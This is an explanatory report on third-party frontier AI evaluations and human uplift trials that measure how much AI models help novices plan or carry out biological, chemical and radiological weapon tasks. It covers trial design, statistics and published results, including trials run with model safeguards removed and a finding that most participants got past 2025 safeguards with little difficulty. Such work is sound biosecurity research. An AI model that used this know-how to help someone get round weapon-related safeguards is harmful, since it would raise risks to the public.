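The cases of gpt-oss and Anthropic's risk reports are unusually well documented, and in both the developer had agreed to the review. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three co-authors (Belfer Center, November 2026), covers a much wider range of cases. It draws on 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, which contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

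They classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might point to a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. Of the 211, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented.

The study counted a response only if the company published a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly credited the outside finding. A company that fixed a problem without announcing it, or described the fix without saying who had found the problem, would count as not having responded. The true rate of action is therefore probably higher than 14%, but the study can't show by how much.

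For example, OpenAI corrected GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio tested it on evading DNA screening. The correction came after the period the study covered, but SecureBio's own account of it would not be enough for it to count under the study's definition. OpenAI would have to document the change itself and credit SecureBio.

The 14% is also not comparable with the nine of 17 recommendations that OpenAI adopted for gpt-oss, so the difference does not show that invited reviewers are several times as effective. OpenAI had limited METR to requests that OpenAI could carry out in 14 business days, and most of them concerned how to run or report tests. The Belfer Center study counted findings of possible hazards, many of which would be harder to fix. Some outside researchers may also publish only after the company has replaced the model they tested.

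Governments made limited use of the findings too. The study found that 40 of the 211 had some documented influence on policy, but only one case involved binding action. So when a company ignores an evaluator's finding, the evaluator usually has no authority to turn to.

Casper and colleagues compared this with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. OpenAI's handling of gpt-oss already had some of these features, since OpenAI responded to METR's recommendations and METR published its own account of which ones OpenAI had carried out. But when METR asked a second time for the criteria behind "High", OpenAI did not have to disclose them.

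## How does a human uplift study work?

A human uplift study directly measures how much a model helps people, which OpenAI's automated tests of gpt-oss could not do. Researchers give the same tasks to two similar groups, one with the model and one with ordinary tools such as a search engine, and compare the results.

The result depends on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they attempt. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that people often act on these studies without clearly understanding when their assumptions stop holding.

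### From recruitment to result

Researchers start by choosing participants who match the person described in the threat model. If that person is a novice, they have to exclude experts, and they may also want to exclude people who know too little to make a serious attempt. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, set both limits. For the biological part, participants needed at least one college course in a relevant life science but could not have a degree in one. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people to fill 527 places across four kinds of weapon.

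Next, the researchers assign people to groups at random. If participants could choose, the keenest or most skilled might pick the model, and their success would look like uplift. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), an independent statistician assigned 153 novices using a public source of random numbers. The 77 people in the model group could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without their safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group.

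Both groups then attempt the same proxy tasks. Hong and colleagues set five laboratory tasks over eight weeks. They gave participants a goal, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of materials, some irrelevant, but no instructions. The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks. Gupta and colleagues instead asked people to write plans for fictional attacks, and experts estimated how likely each plan was to work. A written exercise can cover more of the steps leading to harm than laboratory work can, but its outcome is an expert's opinion, whereas Hong and colleagues could measure whether the work had succeeded.

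Graders should not know which group produced the work, because their expectations could affect the marks. In the laboratory trial, two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both groups before assessment. This also let the researchers safely lower the pass mark for one task after the study. The materials they had supplied made the original mark unrealistic, and they changed it before learning who had been in which group. Written work is harder to disguise, since a grader may recognise a model's style. Participants always know whether they have the model, so their expectations can affect how hard they try.

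Finally, the researchers compare the groups as originally assigned, including people who dropped out. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions. Excluding them would have made the control group look unusually able if people without the model had been more likely to give up.

Some studies observe the same person working both with and without AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), ten people alternated between the two on successive tasks. This removes differences between individuals from the comparison, although people may carry over what they learned from one task to the next. Gupta and colleagues had one group write a plan without the model, then revise it with the model in a second session. No group revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement could have come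 from the extra time. But the researchers counted uplift as material only if the model also helped people who used it from the start, so extra time alone could not have led them to find material uplift.

### What the control group decides

Suppose that 5% of novices complete a task with a search engine, 15% with a model that anyone can already download, and 20% with a new model. The new model's uplift is 15 percentage points over the search engine, which measures what AI has added altogether, but only 5 points over the downloadable model, which measures what this release would add.

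A developer's rules may determine which comparison it needs. OpenAI measures risk against a 2021 baseline and Google DeepMind against a world without generative AI, so both need a control group with no modern AI. A claim about marginal risk, like the one OpenAI made for gpt-oss, requires a control group that can use older or open models. If a developer relies on that comparison alone, small increases in risk could add up unnoticed, which one practitioner called a "boiling frog" problem. A study with both control groups would avoid this problem but would need more participants.

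A control group without AI is also getting harder to create, because search engines now show AI-written answers. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on participants' devices and on the network. Zhang and colleagues told their control group to use a search tab without AI summaries.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend adding a condition in which the model does the task alone. If the model alone outperforms people using it, those people are not making full use of its abilities, and more skilled users might do better. Zhang and colleagues often found that the model alone did better on their computer-based tasks. The comparison is less useful for manual work.

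### The difference and the ratio

Let p₁ be the success rate with the model and p₀ the success rate in the control group. The risk difference is p₁ − p₀, and the risk ratio is p₁/p₀. "Risk" is a term from medicine and here means the chance of success. If the success rate is 5% in the control group and 20% with the model, the risk difference is 15 percentage points and the risk ratio is 4.

A large ratio can accompany a tiny difference. If the success rate rises from 0.01% to 0.04%, the ratio is 4, but the difference is 0.03 percentage points, or three extra successes in 10,000 attempts. If it rises from 40% to 60%, the ratio is 1.5, but there are 2,000 extra successes in 10,000 attempts. The difference is therefore a better guide to how many more attempts would succeed. Even three extra successes could be intolerable if each one killed thousands of people.

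The ratio's advantage is that a fourfold increase is easier to apply to real attacks than a 15-point rise, but only if the model helps as much with the steps the study left out. Success is probably much more common in a well-equipped laboratory than in a real attack, so the 15 points can't simply be added to the chance of an attack succeeding.

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it allows comparisons between tasks with different scoring. If nobody in the control group succeeds but someone with the model does, the ratio is infinite, and they treat this as a warning that the model has given people a new ability. In a small study, the control group could also have no successes by chance. If its true success rate is 5%, a group of 20 will have none about 36% of the time.

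Under Gupta and colleagues' rule, which uses the difference rather than the ratio, an increase counted as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the scale. A fivefold increase in the estimated chance of success, from 1% to 5%, would not qualify. Readers need both success rates and the number of people they are based on, because neither the difference nor the ratio includes this information.

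### How many people does it take?

A study needs enough people to distinguish a real effect from chance. Researchers usually choose a 5% significance level, which means accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm if the model makes no difference. They often also aim for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. The approximate number of people needed in each group is then:

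n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power; *Statistical primer* lists the values for other choices. The part in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance. The denominator matters most because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

For a rise from 5% to 20%, the bracket is 0.16 + 0.0475 = 0.2075 and the squared difference is 0.0225, so each group needs 7.84 × 0.2075 / 0.0225, or about 73 people.

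| Control group | Model group | Risk difference | Risk ratio | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1 point | 2 | About 2,300 |
| 5% | 10% | 5 points | 2 | About 430 |
| 5% | 20% | 15 points | 4 | About 73 |
| 15% | 20% | 5 points | 1.3 | About 900 |
| 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 | About 95 |

*Outcome measurements in orthopedic* gets 433 for the second row, using a slightly different formula in an example about repeat surgery on broken ankles. The fourth row compares the new model with the downloadable one. This comparison takes about 12 times as many people as the one with a search engine, so the question that matters most for marginal risk can be much harder to answer.

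The formula is rough at low success rates. In a control group of 73 with a 5% success rate, only three or four people would typically succeed, and one more or fewer would noticeably change the result. Hong and colleagues saw so few successes that they replaced their planned test with an exact one designed for small counts.

The researchers had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Using 90% power and testing only for improvement, they calculated that they needed about 75 people per group. But only 5% to 7% of each group completed the core tasks. At the control group's actual rate of 6.6%, detecting a doubling would take nearly 320 people per group by the formula above.

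Many earlier studies were even smaller. Vaccaro and colleagues list two by Anthropic with eight and ten people per group. With ten people per group and a control success rate of 5%, a study would have 80% power only if the AI group's success rate were at least about 53%, according to the formula. Studies that score answer quality can need fewer people than those that count only success or failure, but groups this small can still miss important effects.

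### When a study finds no significant difference

A non-significant result means that chance could plausibly explain the difference. It is not evidence of no effect, because in a small study a large effect can be equally plausible. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data were compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

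Vaccaro and colleagues recommend using an equivalence test to support a claim of safety. The researchers decide in advance the smallest effect that would concern them, then check whether the data rule out an effect that large. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of such a threshold. By that standard, Hong and colleagues' result is fairly reassuring about those tasks and participants, but it would not be reassuring if a doubling were dangerous.

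Researchers disagree about whether to guard more against false alarms or missed dangers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance level of 0.5% for new claims, because false alarms would set bad precedents in a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the 5% level but want 95% power, because missing a dangerous model does more harm than a false alarm. Detecting a rise from 5% to 20% would take about 123 people per group with a 0.5% significance level and 80% power, or about 120 with a 5% level and 95% power. For a release decision, the extra participants are better used to increase power, since a developer can withdraw an unnecessary safeguard more easily than it can undo a catastrophe.

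The same disagreement arises when a study measures many outcomes. Each extra outcome is another chance of a false alarm, so Gupta and colleagues applied a correction that makes each result harder to call significant. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections can hide real risks and recommend reporting results both with and without the correction.

### What practitioners say goes wrong

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, asked people who run uplift studies about the difficulties they face. They contacted 53 people, found through published studies and other interviewees' suggestions, and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025. Two researchers separately analysed each transcript for recurring themes. The interviews covered 16 studies, which had a median of 110 participants. Six of the studies were on biology, and three were unlikely to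 become public.

Sixteen interviews can identify problems but can't show how common they are. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the findings may miss difficulties particular to developers' own studies. Paskov and colleagues identified nine challenges and nine possible solutions, including these:

| Problem | Effect on the study | Proposed solution |
|---|---|---|
| The model changes during the study | Participants may use different versions | Developers keep a fixed version available |
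| The baseline shifts over time | Results from different years are hard to compare | Shared conventions for choosing control groups and baselines |
| Participants differ in their skill with AI | The result partly reflects that skill | Measure skill first, balance the groups, or train everyone |
| Controls use AI anyway | The measured uplift shrinks | Restricted laptops, monitoring, and an amnesty for people who admit it |
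| The tasks cover only some routes to the harm | The study can miss uplift on other routes | Shared libraries of tasks |
| Reports omit the methods | Readers can't interpret the result | Advisory boards and fuller reports for selected readers |

Paskov and colleagues considered only one of the nine challenges, changes to the model, to be specific to AI. One interviewee had seen a model refuse more requests after an unannounced update. If every participant gets an update at the same time, the groups remain comparable, but the study measures a mixture of models. Hong and colleagues accepted this mixture and added new models on days 28 and 35 of the 39-day programme. A study that uses one fixed version gives a clearer result, but people may have stopped using that model.

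Differences in skill at using AI are harder to deal with because skill keeps growing. An interviewee suggested that someone new to AI might gain little from it today but succeed after six months of practice. Training participants helps, but a few hours of it can't replace months of experience. A study of today's users may therefore understate the uplift from an open-weight model, which people can keep using for years.

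The effect of cheating is easier to estimate. If 10% of the control group secretly used the model and got its full benefit, a true rise from 5% to 20% would look like a rise from 6.5% to 20%, and the study would need about 95 people per group instead of 73. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 4 of the 76 controls admitted occasional use of AI, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. Paying people for good results makes them try harder, as a real attacker would, but also gives controls a reason to cheat. Zhang and colleagues paid most participants in their written tasks by the hour, with no performance bonus.

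One interviewee also suggested studying staggered product launches, in which some customers get a model before others. This could work well for studying office productivity but would be of little use for weapons, because researchers would have to wait for customers to attempt attacks.

### What a study cannot show

An uplift study mostly measures the average effect on the kind of people who took part, but one unusually capable person might be enough to cause a catastrophe. If one person in 1,000 could use a model to do something exceptionally dangerous, a group of 75 would have about a 93% chance of including no such person.

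Determined experts are difficult to study because there are few of them and they already do well without help. Detecting a rise in their success rate from 60% to 70% would take about 350 experts per group. Researchers also can't recruit actual attackers, so they would have to find people with the same knowledge and motivation.

Studying teams requires even more participants, because the sample size is the number of teams. A study with 73 teams of five in each of two groups would need 730 people. Results from individuals are a poor substitute, because a team can divide the work among specialists and its members can check one another's mistakes.

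Uplift studies are also limited by time. Hong and colleagues gave each participant 156 hours in the laboratory, which is long for an uplift study but short compared with a year of full-time work. Someone with a year could recover from failures that ended a participant's chances of success, and could switch to better models as they appeared. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

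Studies can also make the task easier than it really is. The Frontier Model Forum points out that researchers often supply the goal, the laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to work out or obtain. The success rate in a study could therefore be higher or lower than an attacker's.

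## What have uplift studies found?

Most published uplift trials concern biology, and most of their participants were novices. The earliest trials, with models from 2023, found little or no benefit. With models from 2025, novices did much better on written biology questions but only slightly better, if at all, in the laboratory. A trial published in November 2026 used newer models, but it had no group working without AI.

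### The first trials, with models from 2023

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned participants within each group to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Everyone completed five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Experts marked the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used the model.

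GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 points among the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI acknowledged that a trial of this size could detect only very large effects. OpenAI gave only the biologists a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions, so their larger gain doesn't show that experts benefit more from a model.

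OpenAI also tried to judge whether the gains mattered in practice, choosing 8 out of 10 as the score at which it would become more concerned. On almost every task, more people reached that score with GPT-4 than without it, but again the differences were not significant. OpenAI concluded that researchers did not yet know what size of effect would be meaningful.

According to Gupta and colleagues, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, randomly gave 15 teams either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from summer 2023, and asked them to plan a biological attack. The viability of the two groups' plans did not differ significantly (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. With only 15 teams, though, RAND could easily have missed a substantial effect.

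The two organisations read their non-significant results differently. RAND concluded that the models of the time did not increase access to dangerous information, while OpenAI thought that an unrestricted GPT-4 might help experts find it. OpenAI suggested that the difference might be because it used an unrestricted model and a larger sample, and had participants work individually on shorter tasks. Both trials are now mainly of historical interest.

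### Anthropic's weapon-planning trials

Anthropic measured a much larger effect in 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring biological weapons. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

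Gupta and colleagues list uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, without a significance test. Zhang and colleagues write that the notable uplift in these trials was one reason Anthropic put Opus 4 in a stricter safety category.

A 2.5-fold gain is substantial, but in groups this small, one or two unusually good plans can change the average considerably. The trial also covered only planning, and participants did not have to obtain materials or make anything work.

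Gupta and colleagues list two other Anthropic trials, and neither found uplift. One tested Claude 3 with 30 experts divided into three groups. The other took place in a laboratory with eight people, and Gupta and colleagues found no statistics for it and no record of which Claude version the participants used. Anthropic's own results therefore show the same contrast, with a large gain on written plans and none in laboratory work, although eight people are far too few to show that a model doesn't help.

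### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1, and five could use only the internet. Over about three days, they had to get harmless bacteria to take up a piece of DNA and produce a protein.

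On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 finished, compared with one of the five without it. If o1 made no difference, a lead at least this large would occur by chance about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five people with o1 had finished. The paper gives the control group's total as three but describes only one additional success, which would make two.

Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which could have hidden some of the difference between the groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues thought the task was too easy to measure uplift well. Their observations of how people used AI may be more useful than the success rates. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could use video and audio often told people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Switching to o1 seemed to solve that problem, but participants complained that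 its long answers slowed them down.

The eight-week randomised trial by Hong and colleagues is much stronger evidence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The table gives the results for each task. Its success rates are calculated from the published differences and ratios, except those for cell culture and the core sequence.

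| Task | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
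| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Every interval includes 1, the value for no effect. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among people who stayed for nearly the whole study, 80% of those with AI succeeded at this task, against 63% of the controls, a statistically significant difference. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because it excludes people who dropped out and the researchers did not correct for testing several outcomes.

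Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model to get more information from the small number of successes. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Under the model's assumptions, there was about an 86% chance that AI helped at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so the result is better treated as a reason for another trial than as a firm estimate.

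People with AI also tended to get further before failing. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it. These results are not independent, because a group in which more people start a task will usually stay ahead at the later steps. Still, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the organisation that ran the trial, describes the overall pattern as a positive trend.

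At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of completing the core tasks, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%. It had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 12%. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on when models should refuse biology questions, criticises the trial's low statistical power.

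The low success rates also surprised forecasters. Before the results, subject experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. They overestimated both what novices could do and how much AI would help them. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not let most novices complete this work within 156 hours, but it doesn't rule out that the models doubled a small chance of success.

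### Written questions and attack plans

Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks, using models from the same period. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. Novices with AI scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 5% for novices without it and 22% for experts. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices with AI scored 41%, compared with 10% for novices without it and 31% for experts.

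Zhang and colleagues summarise the overall result as "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the change in accuracy. Accuracy rose by a factor of roughly 3.4, from about 5% to just over 17%. The gain is still large, but the written-test results come from only ten people, who each answered many questions.

AI made no clear difference in one long virology exercise, where the control group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. The researchers had given both groups the paper describing the method they needed, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the advantage of using AI to find the right information. The researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help, which could also explain the result.

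Elsewhere, safeguards seem to have been a minor obstacle. For about 90% of the participants with AI, Zhang and colleagues found no indication of difficulty getting past them. This doesn't prove that the safeguards failed 90% of the time, because participants may not have mentioned every refusal. The finding also applies to the public safeguards of 2025, which predate the stricter biological classifiers on some current models.

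Amazon's trial of complete attack plans, by Gupta and colleagues, gave a less worrying result. The model provided material uplift only for radiological weapons. Experts rated the instructions in 69% of the model-assisted chemical plans as expert-level, but the chemical plans did not meet the rule for material uplift. The model's advice could thus be good without improving the plans enough over what people managed with the internet.

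In biology, Amazon's rule makes the result look more reassuring than it is. Technical experts gave the model-assisted plans an average 7% chance of delivering the weapon. The rule required an increase of at least 10 percentage points on such a measure, which was impossible with an average of only 7%. The plans could have met the rule on other measures, such as accuracy at each stage, but they did not.

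Amazon added training and filters to reduce the model's help with radiological weapons. When Amazon repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

### Why were the gains larger on paper?

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, compares the trials by Hong and Zhang and concludes that AI is lowering the knowledge barriers to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. It also notes that neither trial covered a novice who designs an experiment with AI and then has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. Such a novice could avoid many of the difficulties that stopped Hong's participants.

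The need for hands-on skill probably explains part of the contrast. Participants in both of Hong's groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, and many laboratory techniques are easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions. During the trial, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

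But a lack of hands-on skill can't be the whole explanation, because AI seemed to help with growing cells, which demands careful technique. It didn't help with assembling DNA, where people had to analyse sequences and choose the right materials. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the controls but was no quicker to get them right. At least some of the failure in that task came from gaps in the models' knowledge or from how people used them.

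There is good evidence that users got less from the models on written tasks than the models could provide. On one molecular biology test, novices in Zhang's study scored 25% with AI, while the best model scored 49% alone. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a general test of difficult questions, on which novices with AI beat every model working alone. But some participants had found those questions online, so this result is poor evidence that the novices added anything to the models' answers.

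This explanation is more speculative for the laboratory. About 40% of Hong's AI group never uploaded an image, even though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped. But people who used AI more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more successful at growing cells. They may have needed to ask better questions, or the models may not have been able to help them much further.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between Zhang's and Hong's results. Zhang's interval corresponds to an increase of about 2.4 to 5.3 times from a starting accuracy of 5%, while Hong's combined estimate has an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 times, so the two ranges barely overlap. Small samples better explain disagreements among the weaker trials, such as the one between Anthropic's large gain on acquisition plans and Amazon's lack of material uplift in biology.

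Hong and Zhang both used models from mid-2025, so the age of the models can't explain the difference between their results either. The more important difference is what participants had to do to succeed. In a written test, someone can relay a model's answer and get credit immediately, and a wrong answer loses credit only for that question. In the laboratory, a single mistake can waste days of work, and a novice may be unable to tell whether the instructions or their own technique caused the failure. A model that is right most of the time can therefore greatly improve a test score while adding much less to the chance of finishing a long experiment.

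### Trials with 2026 models

In November 2026, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described a trial with much newer models. The company, which publishes its models' weights, gave Beam to ten novices and Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model, to ten other novices. None had a scientific education. They had five hours to write a plan for recreating a virus from a past pandemic, and an expert marked the plans using a rubric from Nemesys Insights.

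Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but one Kimi user's score of 56 made up about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI acknowledged that the result was not statistically significant but still concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

The trial can't support that conclusion, because it had no group working without AI. It offers some evidence, though weak, that Beam adds little to the help already available from Kimi K3, which is the comparison Reflection AI needed for its marginal risk argument. In a separate test, Beam refused 65% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 36%. If the Beam version in the trial also refused more often, the lower scores with Beam may partly reflect refusals, which an attacker with the weights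 could train away.

The participant who scored 56 may matter more than the group averages. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%, so the novices who could get that far with a free model and five hours might be rare or might be nearly half of the total. Nobody knows how that participant would have done with only a search engine.

The table shows which models each of the main trials tested.

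| Trial | Setting | Models | Group without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Written tasks | GPT-4 | Yes |
| RAND | Attack plans | Models from summer 2023 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Acquisition plans | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, from May 2025 | Yes |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Laboratory | OpenAI's o1, from 2024 | Yes |
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory | Mid-2025 models, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added in August | Yes |
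| Zhang and colleagues | Written and coding tasks | Mid-2025 models | Yes |
| Gupta and colleagues | Attack plans | An unnamed Amazon model before release | Yes |
| Reflection AI | Attack plans | Beam and Kimi K3, from 2026 | No |

None of these trials tested the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a section on a ["Creative Biology Uplift Trial"], but that model is several releases old. The exercises with Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 had no comparison groups. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) still relied on the OpenAI, RAND, Hong and Zhang trials for its evidence on uplift.

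The older results could easily understate how much current models help a novice. Wrong DNA designs held back Hong's participants in 2025, and by November 2026 three open-weight models were succeeding in every attempt at a related design task in Reflection AI's tests. People have also had another year to learn how to use AI. But a novice with better designs still needs manual skill and working equipment, so nobody can calculate the new uplift from the improvement in test scores.

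None of these trials measured how much a model helps people carry out cyberattacks. Developers' cyber tests mostly measure what a model can do alone, which is a sensible priority for models such as GPT-6 Astra that can carry out attacks by themselves. But those tests do not show how much an unskilled person gains from directing such a model, or how much faster a skilled team could work with one.

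For biology, the most useful next study would be a laboratory trial comparing current models with the internet alone. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

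## What would it take to run more uplift studies?

Published uplift trials lag behind the newest models, and several researchers want developers and governments to run them regularly. The main obstacles are shortages of money, skilled staff and time, since a new model may replace the one being tested before the results are in.

### The case for more trials

Vaccaro and colleagues want developers to report uplift as routinely as benchmark scores. They argue that existing tests stop too soon, because benchmarks measure only the model and testers who play the attacker usually finish once it produces something harmful, without checking whether anyone could use it. They also want regulators to set uplift levels that trigger a review, and government institutes to keep a secure register of study plans and results.

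In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) of the research group Epoch AI reviewed the biological tests of eight companies. Automatically marked questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Some sceptics think a novice attacker would fail for lack of practised manual skill or a well-equipped laboratory, and written questions test neither. Ho and Berg concluded that physical trials are probably needed to answer these sceptics, and suggested running such trials regularly, for example every six months. They still thought Anthropic was largely right to strengthen the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 without such evidence.

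SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* defends the cheaper tests. It ranks evidence in four levels: theoretical arguments, tests of the model, uplift trials in a real laboratory, and actual attacks or near misses. Evidence at higher levels is more convincing but costs more, and evidence at the highest level comes too late to prevent harm. Developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and running it on another model costs a fraction of that, while a trial with enough participants costs millions.

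SecureBio's argument is strongest when a model scores badly. A trial adds more when a model scores well, as the leading ones now do in virology, because it can show whether people are able to use the model's answers.

Even a trial that found a large uplift would leave much of the real risk uncertain. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

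### Money, staff and a safe laboratory

The 153 people in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or about 22,600 hours in total. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, paying them would cost about $450,000. A trial would need about 320 people per group to detect a doubling of the low success rate, which would raise the wage bill to about $1.9 million. The organisers would also have to pay for staff, supplies and laboratory space.

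*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) asked 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics what had kept them from doing research with human participants. On a scale from 0 to 4, lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and lack of participants 1.8. One researcher had to abandon a $300,000 study after losing a grant, while another said a computational paper costs under $1,000.

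In its lessons from the Hong trial, METR (2026) instead identifies the main barrier as a shortage of talented people, especially in operations. It recommends pooling efforts to build dedicated teams. The two findings are compatible, because about 71% of Bo's respondents worked in academia, where a few million dollars is a very large grant. A leading developer could easily afford that, but it would still need people who can run a two-month laboratory study with many novices.

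Ethics approval also takes time. Some of Bo's interviewees pointed out that companies and nonprofits often lack a formal review process, but these organizations can use an outside board, as Hong and colleagues did. Romero-Severson and colleagues note that American research without federal funding may not require formal review, but they recommend it to establish the work's legitimacy.

The tasks have to be safe even when a novice gets them wrong. Romero-Severson and colleagues would exclude any procedure that uses hazardous materials or could produce them through a likely mistake, and want someone to watch participants at all times. Hong and colleagues chose harmless materials and kept the tasks biologically unconnected, so a participant who completed them all would not have made anything dangerous. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts also considered whether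 publishing the results would be safe.

These precautions make the tasks less like an attacker's work. Vaccaro and colleagues propose describing each task by features such as the expertise, equipment and time it requires, then checking whether results on one task predict results on similar ones. Their example of an acceptable standard is a proxy task that explains more than a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks. That could leave almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained, and nobody can ethically test whether results on harmless tasks predict success in a real attack.

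To test the most that people can achieve with a model, researchers may also need access to a version without safeguards, as McCaslin and colleagues note. Before release, the developer would have to let dozens of strangers use that version of an unreleased model. Hong and colleagues provided participants with laptops and phones, allowed their use only during sessions and recorded what participants did. Similar controls could reduce the risk of a leak, but an independent team would still need the developer's permission.

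### Can a result arrive before the release?

Hong's participants worked in the laboratory from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and the paper was published on 18 February 2026. In late 2025, before the paper was published, four leading AI developers released major models within 25 days, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

In autumn 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after Mythos 5.1. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than 11 weeks later. An eight-week trial of GPT-6 Astra that began on its release date would have ended less than three weeks before GPT-6.2 Astra came out. SecureBio had about three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra, which was too short to complete such a trial before release.

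Uplift studies can produce usable results well before they are published. Hong and colleagues wrote their analysis code before they learned who had been in which group, so they could calculate the main result soon after the last session. A developer could act on that result without waiting for the paper. The eight weeks of laboratory work are much harder to shorten, because participants need time to grow cells, fail and try again.

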